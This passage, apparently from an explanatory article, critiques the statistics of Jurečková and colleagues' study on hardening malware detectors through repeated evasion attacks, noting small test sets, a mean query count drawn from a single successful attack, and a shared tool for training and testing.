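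The near-perfect final figures are less reliable. To keep the repeated attacks practical, Jurečková and colleagues used only 500 files per family, half of them harmless. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious files, and a detector that misses none of 50 could still have a true miss rate of around 6 percent. They also report that evading the hardened Strab detector took 3,118 queries on average, a hundred times as many as before. But the 1.9 percent evasion rate corresponds to one file out of about 50, so that average comes from a single successful attack.

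Ordinary accuracy did not fall for any family, but there were too few harmless files to reveal a small rise in false alarms. The same tool supplied both the training files and the final test, as in Eykholt and colleagues' experiment. Repeated rounds clearly exhausted what that tool could do with these files, but they did not cover attackers who use a different set of edits.
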